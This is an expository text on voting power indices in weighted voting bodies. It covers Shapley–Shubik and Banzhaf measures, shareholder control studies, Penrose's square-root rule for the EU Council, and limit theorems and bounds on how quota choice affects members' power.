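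Two equal large holders under a simple majority are always at a pitfall point. If they oppose each other, their votes cancel out and the small holders decide. So pitfall points can matter, even though a tiny change in anyone's holding moves the boundary.

### Leech's study of British companies

Leech, in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* (2002), used 444 large British companies to test which index better describes shareholders' power. His data included every holding above 0.25% in 1985 or 1986, and he left out companies with a majority shareholder. The recorded holdings made up between 19% and 99% of a company's shares, with a median of 66%. For the remaining shares he tried two extreme assumptions, one with as few holders as possible and one with infinitely many.

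Leech compared the indices with rules of thumb about how large a holding usually gives control, since he did not observe who controlled each company. In their study of American corporations in the 1920s, Berle and Means put the dividing line at about 20% of the votes, and the London Stock Exchange defined a controlling holding as 30% or more. Leech derived his criteria from these thresholds. The largest holder's index should almost always be close to 1 if the holding is above 30%, often if it is between 20% and 30%, sometimes if it is between 15% and 20%, and virtually never if it is below 15%. The index should also tend to fall as the second-largest holding rises.

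Two pairs of companies show the difference between the indices. The ranges for the Banzhaf index come from the two assumptions about the unrecorded holdings.

| Company | Largest holding | Second largest | Shapley–Shubik index of largest | Banzhaf index of largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun Life | 22.2% | 3.5% | 28% | 98–100% |
| Liberty | 22.6% | 22.6% | 25% | 20–23% |
| Securicor | 31.6% | 7.3% | 45% | 93–97% |
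| Bulgin | 31.0% | 22.2% | 36% | 37–55% |

The Shapley–Shubik index hardly distinguishes Sun Life, which has one large shareholder, from Liberty, which has two of almost equal size. In the sample, it exceeded 0.9 in only 3 or 4 of the 49 companies whose largest holder had more than 30%. Leech rejected it as a measure of shareholder power but found no reason to reject the Banzhaf index.

Leech's figures support the rejection better than they support the Banzhaf index. For holdings above 30%, the Banzhaf index was at least 0.95 in only 29 or 32 of the 49 companies, too few to count as "almost always". For holdings between 20% and 30%, it was that high in 4 or 10 of 85, too few to count as "often". Leech expected exceptions where rival holders were large, and many were. Of the 30 companies with a largest holding of 30–40%, 18 had a second holder with more than 10%.

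The Banzhaf index can also depend heavily on what is assumed about unrecorded holdings. Berisford's largest shareholder, with 5.8%, had a Banzhaf index of 8% under one assumption and 53% under the other. The shareholder's Shapley–Shubik index was 6% under both.

Berle and Means thought that a large minority holder gained control partly by collecting proxies (rights to cast other people's votes) from scattered owners. A 25% holder can gain control when small shareholders hand over their votes or don't vote at all. The Banzhaf index, which treats each shareholder's vote as an independent coin flip, may therefore fit the rules of thumb for the wrong reason.

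Leech tested only a quota of 50%, so his results don't directly show whether a large holder's power collapses at 65%, as the Banzhaf index implies, or stays the same, as the Shapley–Shubik index implies.

Later studies of German companies don't show that any one measure is best either. Prigge (2007), in *The Performance of Measures of Shareholder Influence*, examined listed companies from 1997 to 2000 and tested how well each measure explained the two largest shareholders' representation on the boards. For the largest shareholder, the plain share of votes did as well as any index, and the choice between Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf made little difference. When Prigge excluded companies with a majority shareholder, no measure explained board representation. A power index would be most useful in the remaining companies, since a majority holder's power at a simple majority is obvious.

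Edwards and Weichenrieder (2009), in *Control rights, pyramids, and the measurement of ownership concentration*, judged measures of control by how well they explained the market value of German companies. They favoured measures that, like the Shapley–Shubik index, don't simply equate control with votes. In a 2004 paper that Prigge quotes, they called the Banzhaf index unsatisfactory. Prigge objects that nobody understands the link between control and company value well enough to judge measures this way, and notes that two other studies took the same approach and got different results. Board seats seem a more direct test of these measures, though a shareholder can also influence a company without having any.

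### What a founder or block holder should ask for

For a founder who keeps 20% while everyone else has tiny holdings, a simple majority is a safe choice. It gives the highest possible power by both indices, 25% by one and nearly 100% by the other. The indices disagree about what a higher quota would cost. By the Banzhaf index, the founder's power depends on satisfying

w > |2q − 1|,

which is the earlier condition rearranged. A 60% quota requires a holding of more than 20%, and a two-thirds quota requires more than a third. By the Shapley–Shubik index, a founder with 20% loses nothing until the quota passes 80%.

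The founder's plans may matter more than either index in choosing a quota. At a quota of 30%, a founder with 20% of the votes can pass a proposal with the support of only an eighth of the crowd, but any other group with 30% of the votes can also pass one. At 75%, the founder needs about 69% of the crowd to pass a proposal, and opponents need about 94% of the crowd to pass one without the founder. A founder who expects to propose changes should therefore prefer a lower quota than one who mainly wants to keep the company as it is.

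Choosing a quota is harder when there is a second large shareholder. If a founder holds 30% of the votes and an investor holds 20%, then by the Banzhaf index the best quota for the founder is between 45% and 55%, and the best for the investor is about 60%. By the Shapley–Shubik index, the founder would do best at 30% or 70% and the investor at 20% or 80%. The Shapley–Shubik index is the better guide if small shareholders tend to react to proposals in the same way. In that case, the founder would have no reason to resist a move from 50% to 60%, unless being able to act without the investor mattered more to the founder than a share of the power.

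## Many voters, none dominant: when power follows weight

When a body has dozens of members and none has a very large share of the votes, a member's share of the votes is often close to its share of the power. This holds at almost any quota under the Shapley–Shubik index, but only over a range of quotas under the Banzhaf index, and that range shrinks towards one half as the body grows.

### Power as a slice of a bell curve

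Let the weights sum to 1, so that the quota q is a share of all votes. If the other members' yes votes add up to X, a member with weight w has a swing when X is at least q − w but less than q. Its Banzhaf measure is therefore

ψ = P(q − w ≤ X < q),

where every other member flips a coin.

With many members, X roughly follows a normal distribution. Each of the other members adds either 0 or its weight wⱼ with equal probability, so it contributes wⱼ/2 to the mean and wⱼ²/4 to the variance. The distribution therefore peaks at (1 − w)/2 and has a variance of (Σw² − w²)/4, where Σw² is the sum of all members' squared weights.

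The midpoint between q − w and q is q − w/2, which lies exactly q − ½ above the peak. Every member's slice of the curve is therefore centred at the same distance from the peak, but a heavier member's slice is wider. If the curve were level across each slice and the same for all members, power would be exactly proportional to weight.

Two small effects spoil this:

- The curve bends. Near the peak it arches, so its average height over a wide slice is less than its height in the middle of the slice. Far from the peak it bends the other way, and the average is more than the height in the middle.
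- A heavy member's own vote is missing from X, so its curve is narrower than a light member's. A narrower curve is taller near the peak and lower far from it.

Near a quota of one half, the bending costs heavy members some power and the narrowing gives them some. Far from one half, both effects reverse. To compare their sizes, write σ = ½√Σw² for the standard deviation of the whole body's yes votes, and z = (q − ½)/σ for the number of standard deviations between the quota and one half. Expanding the normal approximation in Słomczyński and Życzkowski (2007), in *From a toy model to the double square root voting system*, gives

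ψ/w ≈ constant × [1 + (1 − z²) w² / (3Σw²)].

The constant depends on the quota but not on the member. The narrowing adds w²/(2Σw²) to the coefficient of (1 − z²), and the bending subtracts w²/(6Σw²), so the narrowing effect is three times as large. Heavy members therefore have slightly more power per vote than light ones when z is below 1, and less when z is above 1.

### The quota at which power matches weight

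At z = 1 the bracket equals 1 for every member, so power is proportional to weight. This happens at

q* ≈ ½ + σ = ½(1 + √Σw²).

The curve's inflection point, where it starts to bend the other way, is one standard deviation from the peak. Making the curve slightly narrower also leaves its height at that point unchanged, so both effects vanish there. Słomczyński and Życzkowski use this argument to derive the formula, which they describe as heuristic.

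Twenty-five equal weights give Σw² = 1/25 and a quota of 60%. Equal members have equal power at any quota, so this figure is useful mainly as the minimum for 25 members. Unequal weights increase Σw² and raise the quota. *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* misprints the formula with 1/Σw² in place of √Σw², which would make the quota for 25 equal members 1,300%.

Swings can be counted exactly for a body in which one member has 2 votes and 24 members have 1 each. The formula gives a quota of 60.2% of the 26 votes, which in practice means 16 votes. At that quota, the heavier member has 3,268,760 swings and each of the others has 1,634,380, exactly half as many.

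| Quota (of 26 votes) | Share of all votes | Power of the 2-vote member relative to a 1-vote member | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 54% | 2.08 | 43% |
| 16 | 62% | 2.00 | 17% |
| 18 | 69% | 1.83 | 4% |
| 20 | 77% | 1.61 | 0.6% |
| 22 | 85% | 1.39 | 0.04% |
| 26 | 100% | 1.00 | practically 0 |

The heavier member's advantage at a bare majority is only 4%, but its loss at high quotas is large. A quota set a little too low therefore distorts power much less than one set far too high.

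The formula makes the shares of power match the weights, but with the quota one standard deviation above the middle, only about 16% of coalitions win, however many members there are. Every member's chance of a swing is also about 39% lower than at a quota of one half, so a member who cares about influencing decisions would prefer the lower quota.

The approximation needs many members, each with a weight well below √Σw². Kurth (2007), in *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union*, gives an example with four countries that hold 45.05%, 25.03%, 20.03% and 9.89% of the votes. The formula gives a quota of 78%, but the best quota is 54.95%. The typical gap between power and weight is more than two and a half times as large at 78% as at the best quota. The best quota is also very sensitive to rounding. If the weights are rounded to one decimal place of a percent, it jumps to somewhere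 between 65.1% and 70.1%.

### The square-root rule for representatives

The formula became politically important because of an older question about how many votes a representative should have. In a council of states, a citizen influences a decision only if their vote decides the outcome at home and their country's vote then decides the outcome in the council.

Suppose a country has N voters, where N is odd, and each flips a coin. One citizen's vote is decisive if the other N − 1 split evenly. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2011), in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, go through Penrose's calculation, which uses Stirling's approximation for factorials and gives a probability of about

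√(2 / (πN)).

A country with four times as many voters therefore gives each of them half the chance of being decisive. A citizen's indirect power is this chance multiplied by the representative's Banzhaf measure. Citizens of all countries have equal power only if each representative's measure is proportional to √N, which is Penrose's *square-root rule*.

In 2003, Germany had 82.5 million people, about 206 times as many as Malta. If everyone voted, a German's vote would be decisive in about one in 11,400 national votes, and a Maltese citizen's in about one in 800. To offset this difference, Germany's representative should have about 14 times as much power as Malta's.

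The rule requires power to be proportional to √N, and giving representatives votes in that proportion does not guarantee this. Życzkowski and Słomczyński imagine a union of one state with 80 million people and eight with 10 million each. If votes are proportional to population and a simple majority decides, the large state has a swing in 255 of 256 cases and each small state in only 1. Square-root weights reduce the ratio from 255 to 4.3, still well above the target of √8, or about 2.8. Raising the quota to 54% lowers it to 2.25, which is too low. Nine states have too few possible coalitions for a close match, and the closest ratio that any quota above one half produces is 2.6. The formula gives a quota of 68.5%, which is in the range that produces this ratio.

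A second argument leads to the same weights. A representative who votes with the majority at home also votes against the minority, so one could measure the representative's real support as the size of the majority minus the size of the minority. Under coin-flip voting, this difference averages √(2N/π). With a quota of 50%, weights proportional to √N then minimize the average number of citizens on the losing side of the council's decisions. This argument therefore does not support a quota of 62%.

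The weak point in both arguments is the assumption that each person votes as if by coin flip. In Germany, this would make the average gap between the two sides about 7,200 people out of 82.5 million, which is implausibly close for a national vote. The size of the gap matters less than how closeness changes with a country's population, but there is evidence against the rule on that point too. Kurth cites research on American presidential elections in which the coin-flip assumption overestimated the chance of a close result in larger states.

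If voters in each country instead share a probability of voting yes, as in Straffin's homogeneity model, a citizen's chance of being decisive is 1/N. Power in the council should then be proportional to population. Real countries presumably fall between the two models.

Kurth defends the square root by arguing that a constitution shouldn't depend on how people have voted in the past. Using past results would also let voters affect the weight of their future votes by how they vote now. This is a fair reason to ignore the voting records of particular countries, but a weaker reason to assume that citizens of the same country vote independently, since in every country they share news, parties and an economy.

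### The Jagiellonian Compromise

The *Jagiellonian Compromise* combined square-root weights with the quota at which power matches weight. The media named it after the university in Kraków where both of its authors worked. Since each country's weight is its √N divided by the sum of all the countries' √N, the formula for the quota becomes

q* ≈ ½(1 + √(ΣN) / Σ√N).

Słomczyński and Życzkowski compared this with the best quota found by computer for the EU at three dates:

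| Members | Best quota by computer | Formula using the weights | Formula assuming equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (1995) | 64.4% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| 25 (2004) | 62.0% | 62.2% | 60.0% |
| 27 (2007) | 61.5% | 61.6% | 59.6% |

For a union whose members' populations change, Życzkowski and Słomczyński averaged the quota over random population distributions. Their result is the rule of thumb ½ + 1/√(πn) for n members, or 60.9% for 27.

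In *Penrose voting system and optimal quota*, Słomczyński and Życzkowski report that at a quota of 61.4%, Germany has 9.55% of the votes and 9.54% of the power, and no country's two figures differ by more than 0.01 percentage points. This match is closer than one might expect, because Germany's weight, at about 0.4 times √Σw², is hardly negligible.

The exact quota matters less than these figures suggest. By the normal approximation, Germany has about 6% more power per vote than Malta at a quota of 50%, the same at 61.6%, and 12% less at 70%. In *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers*, Machover (2007) says that any quota from 55% to 69% would be almost as fair. He advised supporters of the square-root rule not to insist on a particular quota, both for this reason and because hardly any politician would understand the formula behind it.

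Politicians did not favour the weights either. Before the Nice summit of December 2000, Sweden proposed votes roughly proportional to the square root of population, with a quota of 71.57%, but found little support. Poland argued for the Jagiellonian Compromise at the EU summit of June 2007 and was, in Machover's account, virtually isolated. The summit instead chose the present double majority of states and population, which came into use in 2014.

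The double majority gives the largest and smallest countries more power than the square-root system does, and middle-sized countries less. Its population test favours large countries, and its test that counts states favours small ones. Poland would have had 6.5% of the Banzhaf index under the square-root system, compared with 5.9% under the double majority. Germany would have had 9.5%, compared with 11.9%. Machover expected countries with about 11 million people, such as Greece, Portugal and Belgium, to gain the most from a square-root rule, and thought a coalition of middle-sized states might one day revive it.

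Square-root voting has had more success in less contested settings. Słomczyński and Życzkowski list several organisations that have used it, including the International Federation of Operational Research Societies and the International Mycological Association.

### Penrose's limit theorem

As a body grows, √Σw² normally shrinks and the proportional quota falls towards one half. With equal weights, the quota is 60% for 25 members, 55% for 100 and 50.5% for 10,000. So in a very large body, a simple majority should give each member power in proportion to its votes.

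Penrose reached this conclusion in 1952 with the approximation

ψ ≈ w √(2 / (πΣw²)),

which is the height of the bell curve at its peak multiplied by w. *Penrose's limit theorem* is the claim that, if members keep joining while the quota stays at half the total, the ratio of any two members' Banzhaf measures approaches the ratio of their weights. Penrose gave only an outline of an argument, and the claim needs extra conditions.

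Lindner and Machover (2003), in *L S Penrose's limit theorem*, give a counterexample with one member that has 1 vote and n members that have 2 each. At a quota of half the total, the 1-vote member is a dummy when n is odd and has the same power as everyone else when n is even. As n grows, the ratio of its power to another member's therefore alternates between 0 and 1 rather than converging to ½, the ratio of their weights. Luxembourg had this problem in 1958, and adding more countries with even weights would not have solved it.

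They proved the theorem for bodies whose weights are whole numbers and take only finitely many values. The weights that keep recurring must also have no common divisor greater than 1, which rules out the counterexample because only the weight 2 recurs there. Under these conditions, the possible totals near the middle become almost equally likely. A member with w votes has a swing at w of these totals, so its power is proportional to w.

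The limit on the number of different weights matters too. Kurz (2018), in *A note on limit results for the Penrose-Banzhaf index*, considers one holder with 2n² votes among 2n³ holders with one vote each. For n = 100 and a quota of one half, the large holder has 20,000 of the 2,020,000 votes, or about 1%, but more than 98% of the Banzhaf index. As in the company with one 20% shareholder, the small holders' votes split so evenly that the large one decides almost every proposal. A member with a small share of the votes can therefore still dominate unless its weight is also small compared with the random variation in everyone else's votes.

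Lindner and Machover considered such failures contrived, and real examples gave this view some support. Under the Treaty of Nice's rule for 27 EU members, with a quota of about 74%, each country's Banzhaf index was within 10% of its share of the votes. Under another rule, with a quota nearer one half, it was within 1%. They conjectured that the theorem holds with probability 1 for randomly chosen weights and quotas, including quotas far from one half.

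That turned out to be wrong for the Banzhaf measure. Lindner and Owen published counterexamples in 2007, and Kurz gives a simple one in which half the members have 2 votes and half have 1. At every quota other than one half, the ratio of a 2-vote member's power to a 1-vote member's power approaches a value other than 2 as the number of members grows.

### Large bodies at other quotas

de Raaij and colleagues found what the ratio approaches instead. Their theorem covers members who vote yes with any fixed probability, and it makes power proportional to weight when that probability equals the quota, the idea behind their "adaptive" index. For ordinary coin-flip voting, the formula reduces to

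ψ₁/ψ₂ → tanh(λw₁/2) / tanh(λw₂/2).

Here the weights are whole numbers of votes, tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, and λ depends on the quota and on how common each weight is. Besides the condition on common divisors, the theorem requires the share of members with each weight to approach a limit as the body grows.

A short count gives the same formula as the published proof, which uses a technique called exponential tilting. In a large body with a quota well above one half, raising the required total slightly reduces the number of coalitions that can reach it, by about the same factor, r, for each extra vote. A coalition that includes a member with w votes needs only q − w votes from the others to win, while a coalition without that member needs q. Winning coalitions with the member therefore outnumber those without it by about rʷ to 1.

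The member's number of swings is the number of winning coalitions that include it minus the number that don't, because any coalition that wins without the member also wins with it. As a share of all winning coalitions, this is

(rʷ − 1) / (rʷ + 1) = tanh(λw/2), with λ = ln r.

The quota determines r. Almost all winning coalitions in a large body only just reach the quota, and a member with w votes belongs to a share rʷ/(1 + rʷ) of them. The average weight of these coalitions must therefore equal the quota. If the body has two members with 1 vote for every member with 2 votes, this condition is

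r/(1 + r) + r²/(1 + r²) = 2q,

and the ratio of the heavier member's power to a lighter one's simplifies to 1 + 2r/(1 + r²). Solving for r gives:

| Quota | r | Winning coalitions that include a given 1-vote member | Winning coalitions that include a given 2-vote member | Ratio of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 50% | 2.00 |
| 66.7% | 1.60 | 61.5% | 71.8% | 1.90 |
| 80% | 2.64 | 72.5% | 87.5% | 1.66 |
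| 95% | 10.08 | 91.0% | 99.0% | 1.20 |

(At 50%, the members' shares of the winning coalitions both approach one half, but the heavier member's stays twice as far above it.)

The table also shows why extra votes lose their value. At a quota of 95%, a member with 1 vote already belongs to 91% of the winning coalitions. A second vote can raise that share by at most 9 percentage points, because it cannot exceed 100%.

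The ratio depends on the mix of members as well as the quota. If the body has two 2-vote members for each 1-vote member, de Raaij and colleagues calculate a ratio of 1.75 at an 80% quota, compared with 1.66 for the mix above. They also prove that a heavier member's advantage over a lighter one is greatest at a quota of one half and falls steadily on either side.

The formula is fairly accurate even for small bodies. For the body with one 2-vote member and 24 others, it predicts a ratio of 1.45 at a quota of 21 votes, and the exact count gives 1.50. The formula doesn't capture the slight advantage that heavy members have at quotas just above one half, but this advantage disappears as the body grows.

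At a fixed quota of two thirds, adding members doesn't bring Banzhaf power into line with weight. A member with twice the votes still has a modest loss of 5%, and at a quota of 80% the loss is 17%.

### Why the Shapley–Shubik index stays proportional

Neyman proved in 1982 that the Shapley–Shubik index behaves differently. If every member's weight is small enough, and the quota is not within a few members' weights of 0 or 1, the differences between the members' indices and their weights add up to almost nothing. More precisely, for any tolerance ε there are constants δ and K such that

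Σ|φᵢ − wᵢ| < ε

whenever the largest weight Δ is below δ and the quota lies between KΔ and 1 − KΔ. A quota of 80% or 95% is therefore as good as 50%, provided the body is large enough.

The measures differ because they use different voting models. When members share a random probability of voting yes, the yes total in a large body is equally likely to fall anywhere, so a member with weight w has a swing with probability of about w at any of these quotas. If each member instead flips a coin, the totals cluster around one half, and their probability changes steeply near every other quota.

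In an assembly of thousands, a proposal almost never reaches a quota of 80% under coin-flip voting. The Banzhaf ratio of 1.66 at that quota therefore compares two members' tiny chances of casting the deciding vote, which is a reason for caution, though the ratio can still be correct.

Neyman's theorem limits the total error, summed over all members, but a few members can still have power far out of proportion to their weight. The lone 1-vote member among many with 2 votes is a dummy at every even quota, so its Shapley–Shubik index is also zero. The total error still approaches zero as the body grows, because that member's share of the votes becomes negligible. Lindner and Machover used Neyman's result to prove that the ratio of any two members' indices approaches the ratio of their weights, as long as the members with each of these weights together keep at least some fixed fraction of all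 the votes.

### How large is large enough?

Neyman's theorem doesn't say how small the weights must be in practice. Kurz (2018), in *Approximating Power by Weights*, looked for limits on the error that apply to a single finite body. They have the form

Σ|pᵢ − wᵢ| ≤ cΔ / min(q, 1 − q),

where pᵢ is member i's share of power and c is a constant. The error can be large if one member is heavy or the quota is extreme.

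Kurz proved the bound with c = 2 for the *nucleolus*, an index that divides power to minimize the worst-treated coalition's complaint. With c = 4, the bound holds for any index whose values could serve as weights for the same rule. For the Shapley–Shubik index, Kurz only conjectures that c = 5 is enough. The conjecture is based on a check of every weighted rule with up to nine members, using the smallest whole-number weights that produce each rule.

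No such bound can hold for the Banzhaf index at every quota. In a body with equal numbers of 1-vote and 2-vote members, the largest weight shrinks towards zero as the body grows, but the total error at a quota of 80% stays at about 7%. For a quota of one half, Kurz conjectures a bound that also depends on the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest.

These bounds are useful mainly for bodies where every member has a very small share of the votes. If nobody has more than 1% of the votes and the quota is two thirds, the nucleolus differs from the weights by at most 6% in total, and the conjecture would limit the difference for the Shapley–Shubik index to 15%. For the EU with square-root weights and a quota of 61.5%, where Germany has 9.55% of the votes, the limits are 50% and 124%. Any two sets of shares can differ by at most 200% in total, so for a body of 27 members it makes more sense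 to calculate the indices than to rely on the bounds.

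## How large the effect can be, at worst and on average

In a small body, members with almost the same number of votes can have very unequal power. Suppose five members hold 19, 20, 20, 20 and 21 votes, 100 in all. At a quota of 59, any three members can pass a proposal and no two can, so all five have equal power. At a quota of 60, the heaviest member has 9 swings, the lightest has 3 and each of the others has 5, so their Banzhaf indices are 9/27, 3/27 and 5/27.

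The five members can form ten groups of three. When the quota reaches 60, three of these groups stop winning because each consists of the 19-vote member and two 20-vote members, who have only 59 votes together. The other seven have at least 60 votes and still win. At any step, a member loses a swing for each newly failing group it belongs to and gains one for each it does not belong to. The 19-vote member is in all three failing groups, so it drops from 6 swings to 3, while the 21-vote member is in none of them and rises from 6 to 9.

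| Quota | Shapley–Shubik index: 19 votes, 20 votes, 21 votes | Swings (out of 16) | Winning coalitions (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42–59 | 20%, 20%, 20% | 6, 6, 6 | 16 |
| 60 | 10%, 18.3%, 35% | 3, 5, 9 | 13 |
| 61 | 5%, 21.7%, 30% | 1, 5, 7 | 9 |
| 62–79 | 20%, 20%, 20% | 4, 4, 4 | 6 |
| 80 | 15%, 15%, 40% | 3, 3, 5 | 5 |
| 81 | 0%, 25%, 25% | 0, 2, 2 | 2 |
| 82–100 | 20%, 20%, 20% | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

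Quotas from 1 to 41 give the same distributions of power as those from 60 to 100, in reverse order, so power is unequal at only eight of the 100 quotas. At each of those eight, the heaviest member's Shapley–Shubik index is exactly 25 percentage points above the lightest member's.

A formula from Oren and colleagues explains why the gap is either large or absent. If member j is heavier than member i, then

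φⱼ − φᵢ = 1/(n − 1) × Σ Pr[q − wⱼ ≤ w(S) < q − wᵢ].

The sum runs over group sizes from 0 to n − 2. For each size, S is a random group of that many members other than i and j. The condition in brackets holds when S would win with j but not with i.

Apart from the 21-vote and 19-vote members, each member has 20 votes, so S can only weigh 0, 20, 40 or 60. The range in the formula covers only two whole numbers, so it usually contains none of these totals, and the two members have equal power. When it does contain one, every group of that size falls in the range, and the gap in power is 1/4.

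Making the weights more similar does not shrink this gap. With weights of 1,999, 2,000 (three times) and 2,001, the gap is still 25 percentage points, though at only eight of the 10,000 possible quotas. Under the averaging rule, a gap this large can occur at only a few quotas, because the members' average difference in power across all quotas must equal their small difference in vote share.

### Weights from random ballots

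Nearly equal weights arise naturally in an election where voters have no overall preference. Oren and colleagues assume that each of m voters picks one of n parties at random, with equal probability, and that each party's weight is its number of votes. The average weight is then m/n. In their simulation of 10,000 voters and 30 parties, the power indices rose and fell as the quota increased, repeating about every 333 votes. The largest and smallest parties had equal power through most of each cycle, but their power differed when the quota was near a multiple of 333.

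The same researchers state the result more precisely in a later paper. As Bachrach, Filmus and colleagues, in *A Characterization of Voting Power for Discrete Weight Distributions*, prove, all parties have a Shapley–Shubik index of exactly 1/n at every quota that is more than

√(3nm)

votes away from all multiples of m/n, with probability at least 1 − 2(2/e)ⁿ. With a million voters and ten parties, the average weight is 100,000 and the required distance is about 5,500. The chance is therefore at least 90% that the parties have equal power at some 89% of all quotas.

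The proof starts with the combined votes of any k parties, which average km/n. By a standard bound on random variation, a given group's total differs from its average by more than √(3nm) votes with probability at most 2e⁻ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ groups, so the probability that at least one total differs by that much is at most 2(2/e)ⁿ. If none do, replacing one party in a group with another keeps the total close to the same multiple of m/n. A quota far from every such multiple can't lie between the old total and the new one, so the replacement never changes the outcome, and all parties have equal power.

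Every quota is within half an average weight of a multiple of the average weight, so the theorem is informative only if m exceeds 12n³. For 30 parties, that requires more than 324,000 voters. The simulation showed the same pattern with far fewer voters, which suggests that the theorem's requirement is stricter than necessary.

Parties can have quite different power when the quota is close to a multiple of the average weight. If the quota equals the average, a party above the average is pivotal if it joins first, or second after a party below the average. Its index is about 1/n + 1/(2n), or 3/(2n). A party below the average is pivotal only if it joins second after another party below the average, so its index is about 1/(2n), half an equal share. The strongest party has about three times the power of the weakest, more than the "roughly double" that Oren and colleagues mention.

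At a quota of ℓ average weights, the weakest party can be pivotal only if it joins in position ℓ or just after. Its chances depend on two quantities:

- **Its shortfall.** The weakest party is typically below the average by an amount on the order of √(m log n / n).
- **The variation in the others' votes.** When ℓ is small, the combined votes of the parties ahead of it vary by about √(ℓm/n).

If ℓ is much smaller than log n, the shortfall is larger than the variation. The weakest party then almost never reaches the quota in position ℓ but is pivotal in the next position about half the time, so its expected index is about 1/(2n). This result requires m to be at least of order n³ log n. By the mirror rule, it also applies to quotas a few average weights below the total.

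Near the middle, ℓ is a fixed fraction of n and the variation is much larger than the shortfall. The weakest party is then pivotal in about half the cases in each of the two positions, so its voting power is nearly 1/n. Bachrach and colleagues prove that the gap between its power and 1/n is at most of order √(log n / n³), provided m is at least of order n³.

The gap shrinks slowly, however. A normal approximation gives the weakest of 30 parties about 69% of an equal share when the quota is half the total, and the weakest of 1,000 parties about 92%. In the committee with 19, 20 and 21 votes, the gap doesn't shrink at all, because the three members in between have identical weights and their totals can't vary.

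If members' weights differ widely, the cycles disappear. In *Shapley Values in Weighted Voting Games with Random Weights*, Filmus, Oren and Soundararajan (2016) drew each weight independently, for example uniformly between 0 and 1. At nearly every quota, the largest member has an expected Shapley–Shubik index of 2/n and the smallest about 2/n². In a body of 20, these are 10% and about 0.4%.

Adding up the members' weights in a random order shows why the quota stops mattering. A member with weight w is pivotal if the total before it joins is below the quota by no more than w. Successive totals are on average μ apart, where μ is the average weight, so about w/μ of them fall in that range. The member is equally likely to join at any of the n positions, so its index is about w/(nμ), its share of the votes, whatever the quota. This works when the weights differ widely, because the totals can then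 land anywhere after the first few members have joined. If the weights are nearly equal, the totals cluster around multiples of μ, and the index depends heavily on whether a cluster falls inside the range.

These are expected values, and a particular set of weights can still produce jumps as the quota changes.

### The worst case

For arbitrary weights, changing the quota can matter far more. Zuckerman and colleagues consider n − 1 members with one vote each and one member with n votes. At a quota of 1, everyone has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/n. At a quota of n, the largest member is a dictator and the rest are dummies. Raising the quota from 1 to n therefore multiplies the largest member's index by n and its Banzhaf measure by 2ⁿ⁻¹.

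Changing the quota can change the largest member's Shapley–Shubik index by at most a factor of n, the number of members. The index can't exceed 1, and it is at least 1/n because no other member has more power and the indices sum to 1. For any other member the factor has no limit, since that member's power can fall to zero.

There is a limit on how many percentage points a member can gain or lose. Number the members from lightest to heaviest. Member i and the heavier members number n − i + 1 in all, and each of the others in this group has at least as much power as member i. Its index is therefore at most

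1 / (n − i + 1),

and no change of quota can move it further than that. For the largest member, the limit is 1 − 1/n.

Weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on reach all of these limits. With five members, the Shapley–Shubik indices are:

| Quota | 1 vote | 2 votes | 4 votes | 8 votes | 16 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
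| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At each of these quotas, any member whose votes meet the quota can pass a proposal alone, and the other members together fall one vote short. The 8-vote member therefore drops from half the power to none when the quota rises from 8 to 16.

For the Banzhaf measure of any member except the largest, Zuckerman and colleagues prove that the greatest possible change is

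C(n − i, k) / 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where k is half of n − i, rounded down. This is the chance that exactly k of the n − i heavier members vote yes if each flips a coin. The lightest of five members can gain or lose at most 3/8. With weights 1, 2, 2, 2 and 2, it does so between a quota of 2, where it is a dummy, and a quota of 5, where it has a swing whenever exactly two of the others vote yes. For the lightest of 27 members, the limit is still about 15%.

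Other bounds compare power with votes. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games*, by Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, divides members into small ones with one vote and big ones with more. At any quota, the big members' combined Shapley–Shubik index is at most twice their combined share of the votes. There is no similar lower bound. If one member has k votes, k others have one each and the quota is 2k, the big member has half the votes but only 1/(k + 1) of the power.

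They also prove that a member with w votes never has an index above w/n. Every member adds at least one vote, so for any order of the other members, this member can be pivotal in at most w of the n positions. The same reasoning explains the peak of 40% in the committee with nearly equal weights. Successive vote totals in that committee are at least 19 votes apart, so the 21-vote member can be pivotal in at most two of the five positions.

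For the Banzhaf index, Gafni and colleagues find no limit on the ratio of power to votes. In Kurz's example of one large holder among two million small ones, the ratio is about 100.

Bachrach and colleagues consider such worst-case results unsatisfying because they show only that power can vary widely for some weights. That complaint is fair for someone designing a typical council, but the bounds are more useful to a member who must accept a quota before knowing who else will join.

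### Why some weights allow no fully separating quota

A designer might want members with different weights to have different power. Zuckerman and colleagues show that setting the quota equal to a member's weight always gives that member strictly more power than every lighter member. But sometimes no quota separates all the members at once, as in the 4-2-1 committee. Whenever each weight exceeds the sum of all the lighter ones, two of the three lightest members tie at every quota.

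The proof removes the heaviest member and checks what happens to the rest:

- If the quota is no more than the heaviest member's weight, this member can win alone. The others have swings only when it votes no, and these are the swings they would have without it at the same quota.
- If the quota is higher, nothing can pass without the heaviest member, because the others together weigh less than it does. They have swings only when it votes yes, and these are the swings they would have without it at a quota reduced by its weight.

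Either way, any tie among the remaining members carries over to the full body. Repeating the step eventually leaves the three lightest members, where a short check of the possible quotas, like the 4-2-1 table, always finds a tie. (If the remaining quota is more than these members can reach, they are all dummies and tie anyway.)

Such weights could come from a very lopsided election. Bachrach and colleagues consider parties ranked by popularity, where each party's popularity is the same fraction, less than half, of that of the party ranked just above it. With enough voters, the vote totals are almost certainly weights of this kind. The number of voters needed grows exponentially with the number of parties, so real examples are likely to have only a few parties.

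### How hard it is to find a helpful quota

Someone who wants to help or harm a particular member would find some questions about the quota easy and others very hard:

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Which quota gives this member its highest Shapley–Shubik index? | Easy: its own weight |
| Is the current quota just as good for it? | coNP-hard |
| Can any quota make it a dummy? | Easy |
| Which quota gives it its lowest Banzhaf measure? | Easy |
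| Is the current quota its worst by the Shapley–Shubik index? | coNP-hard |
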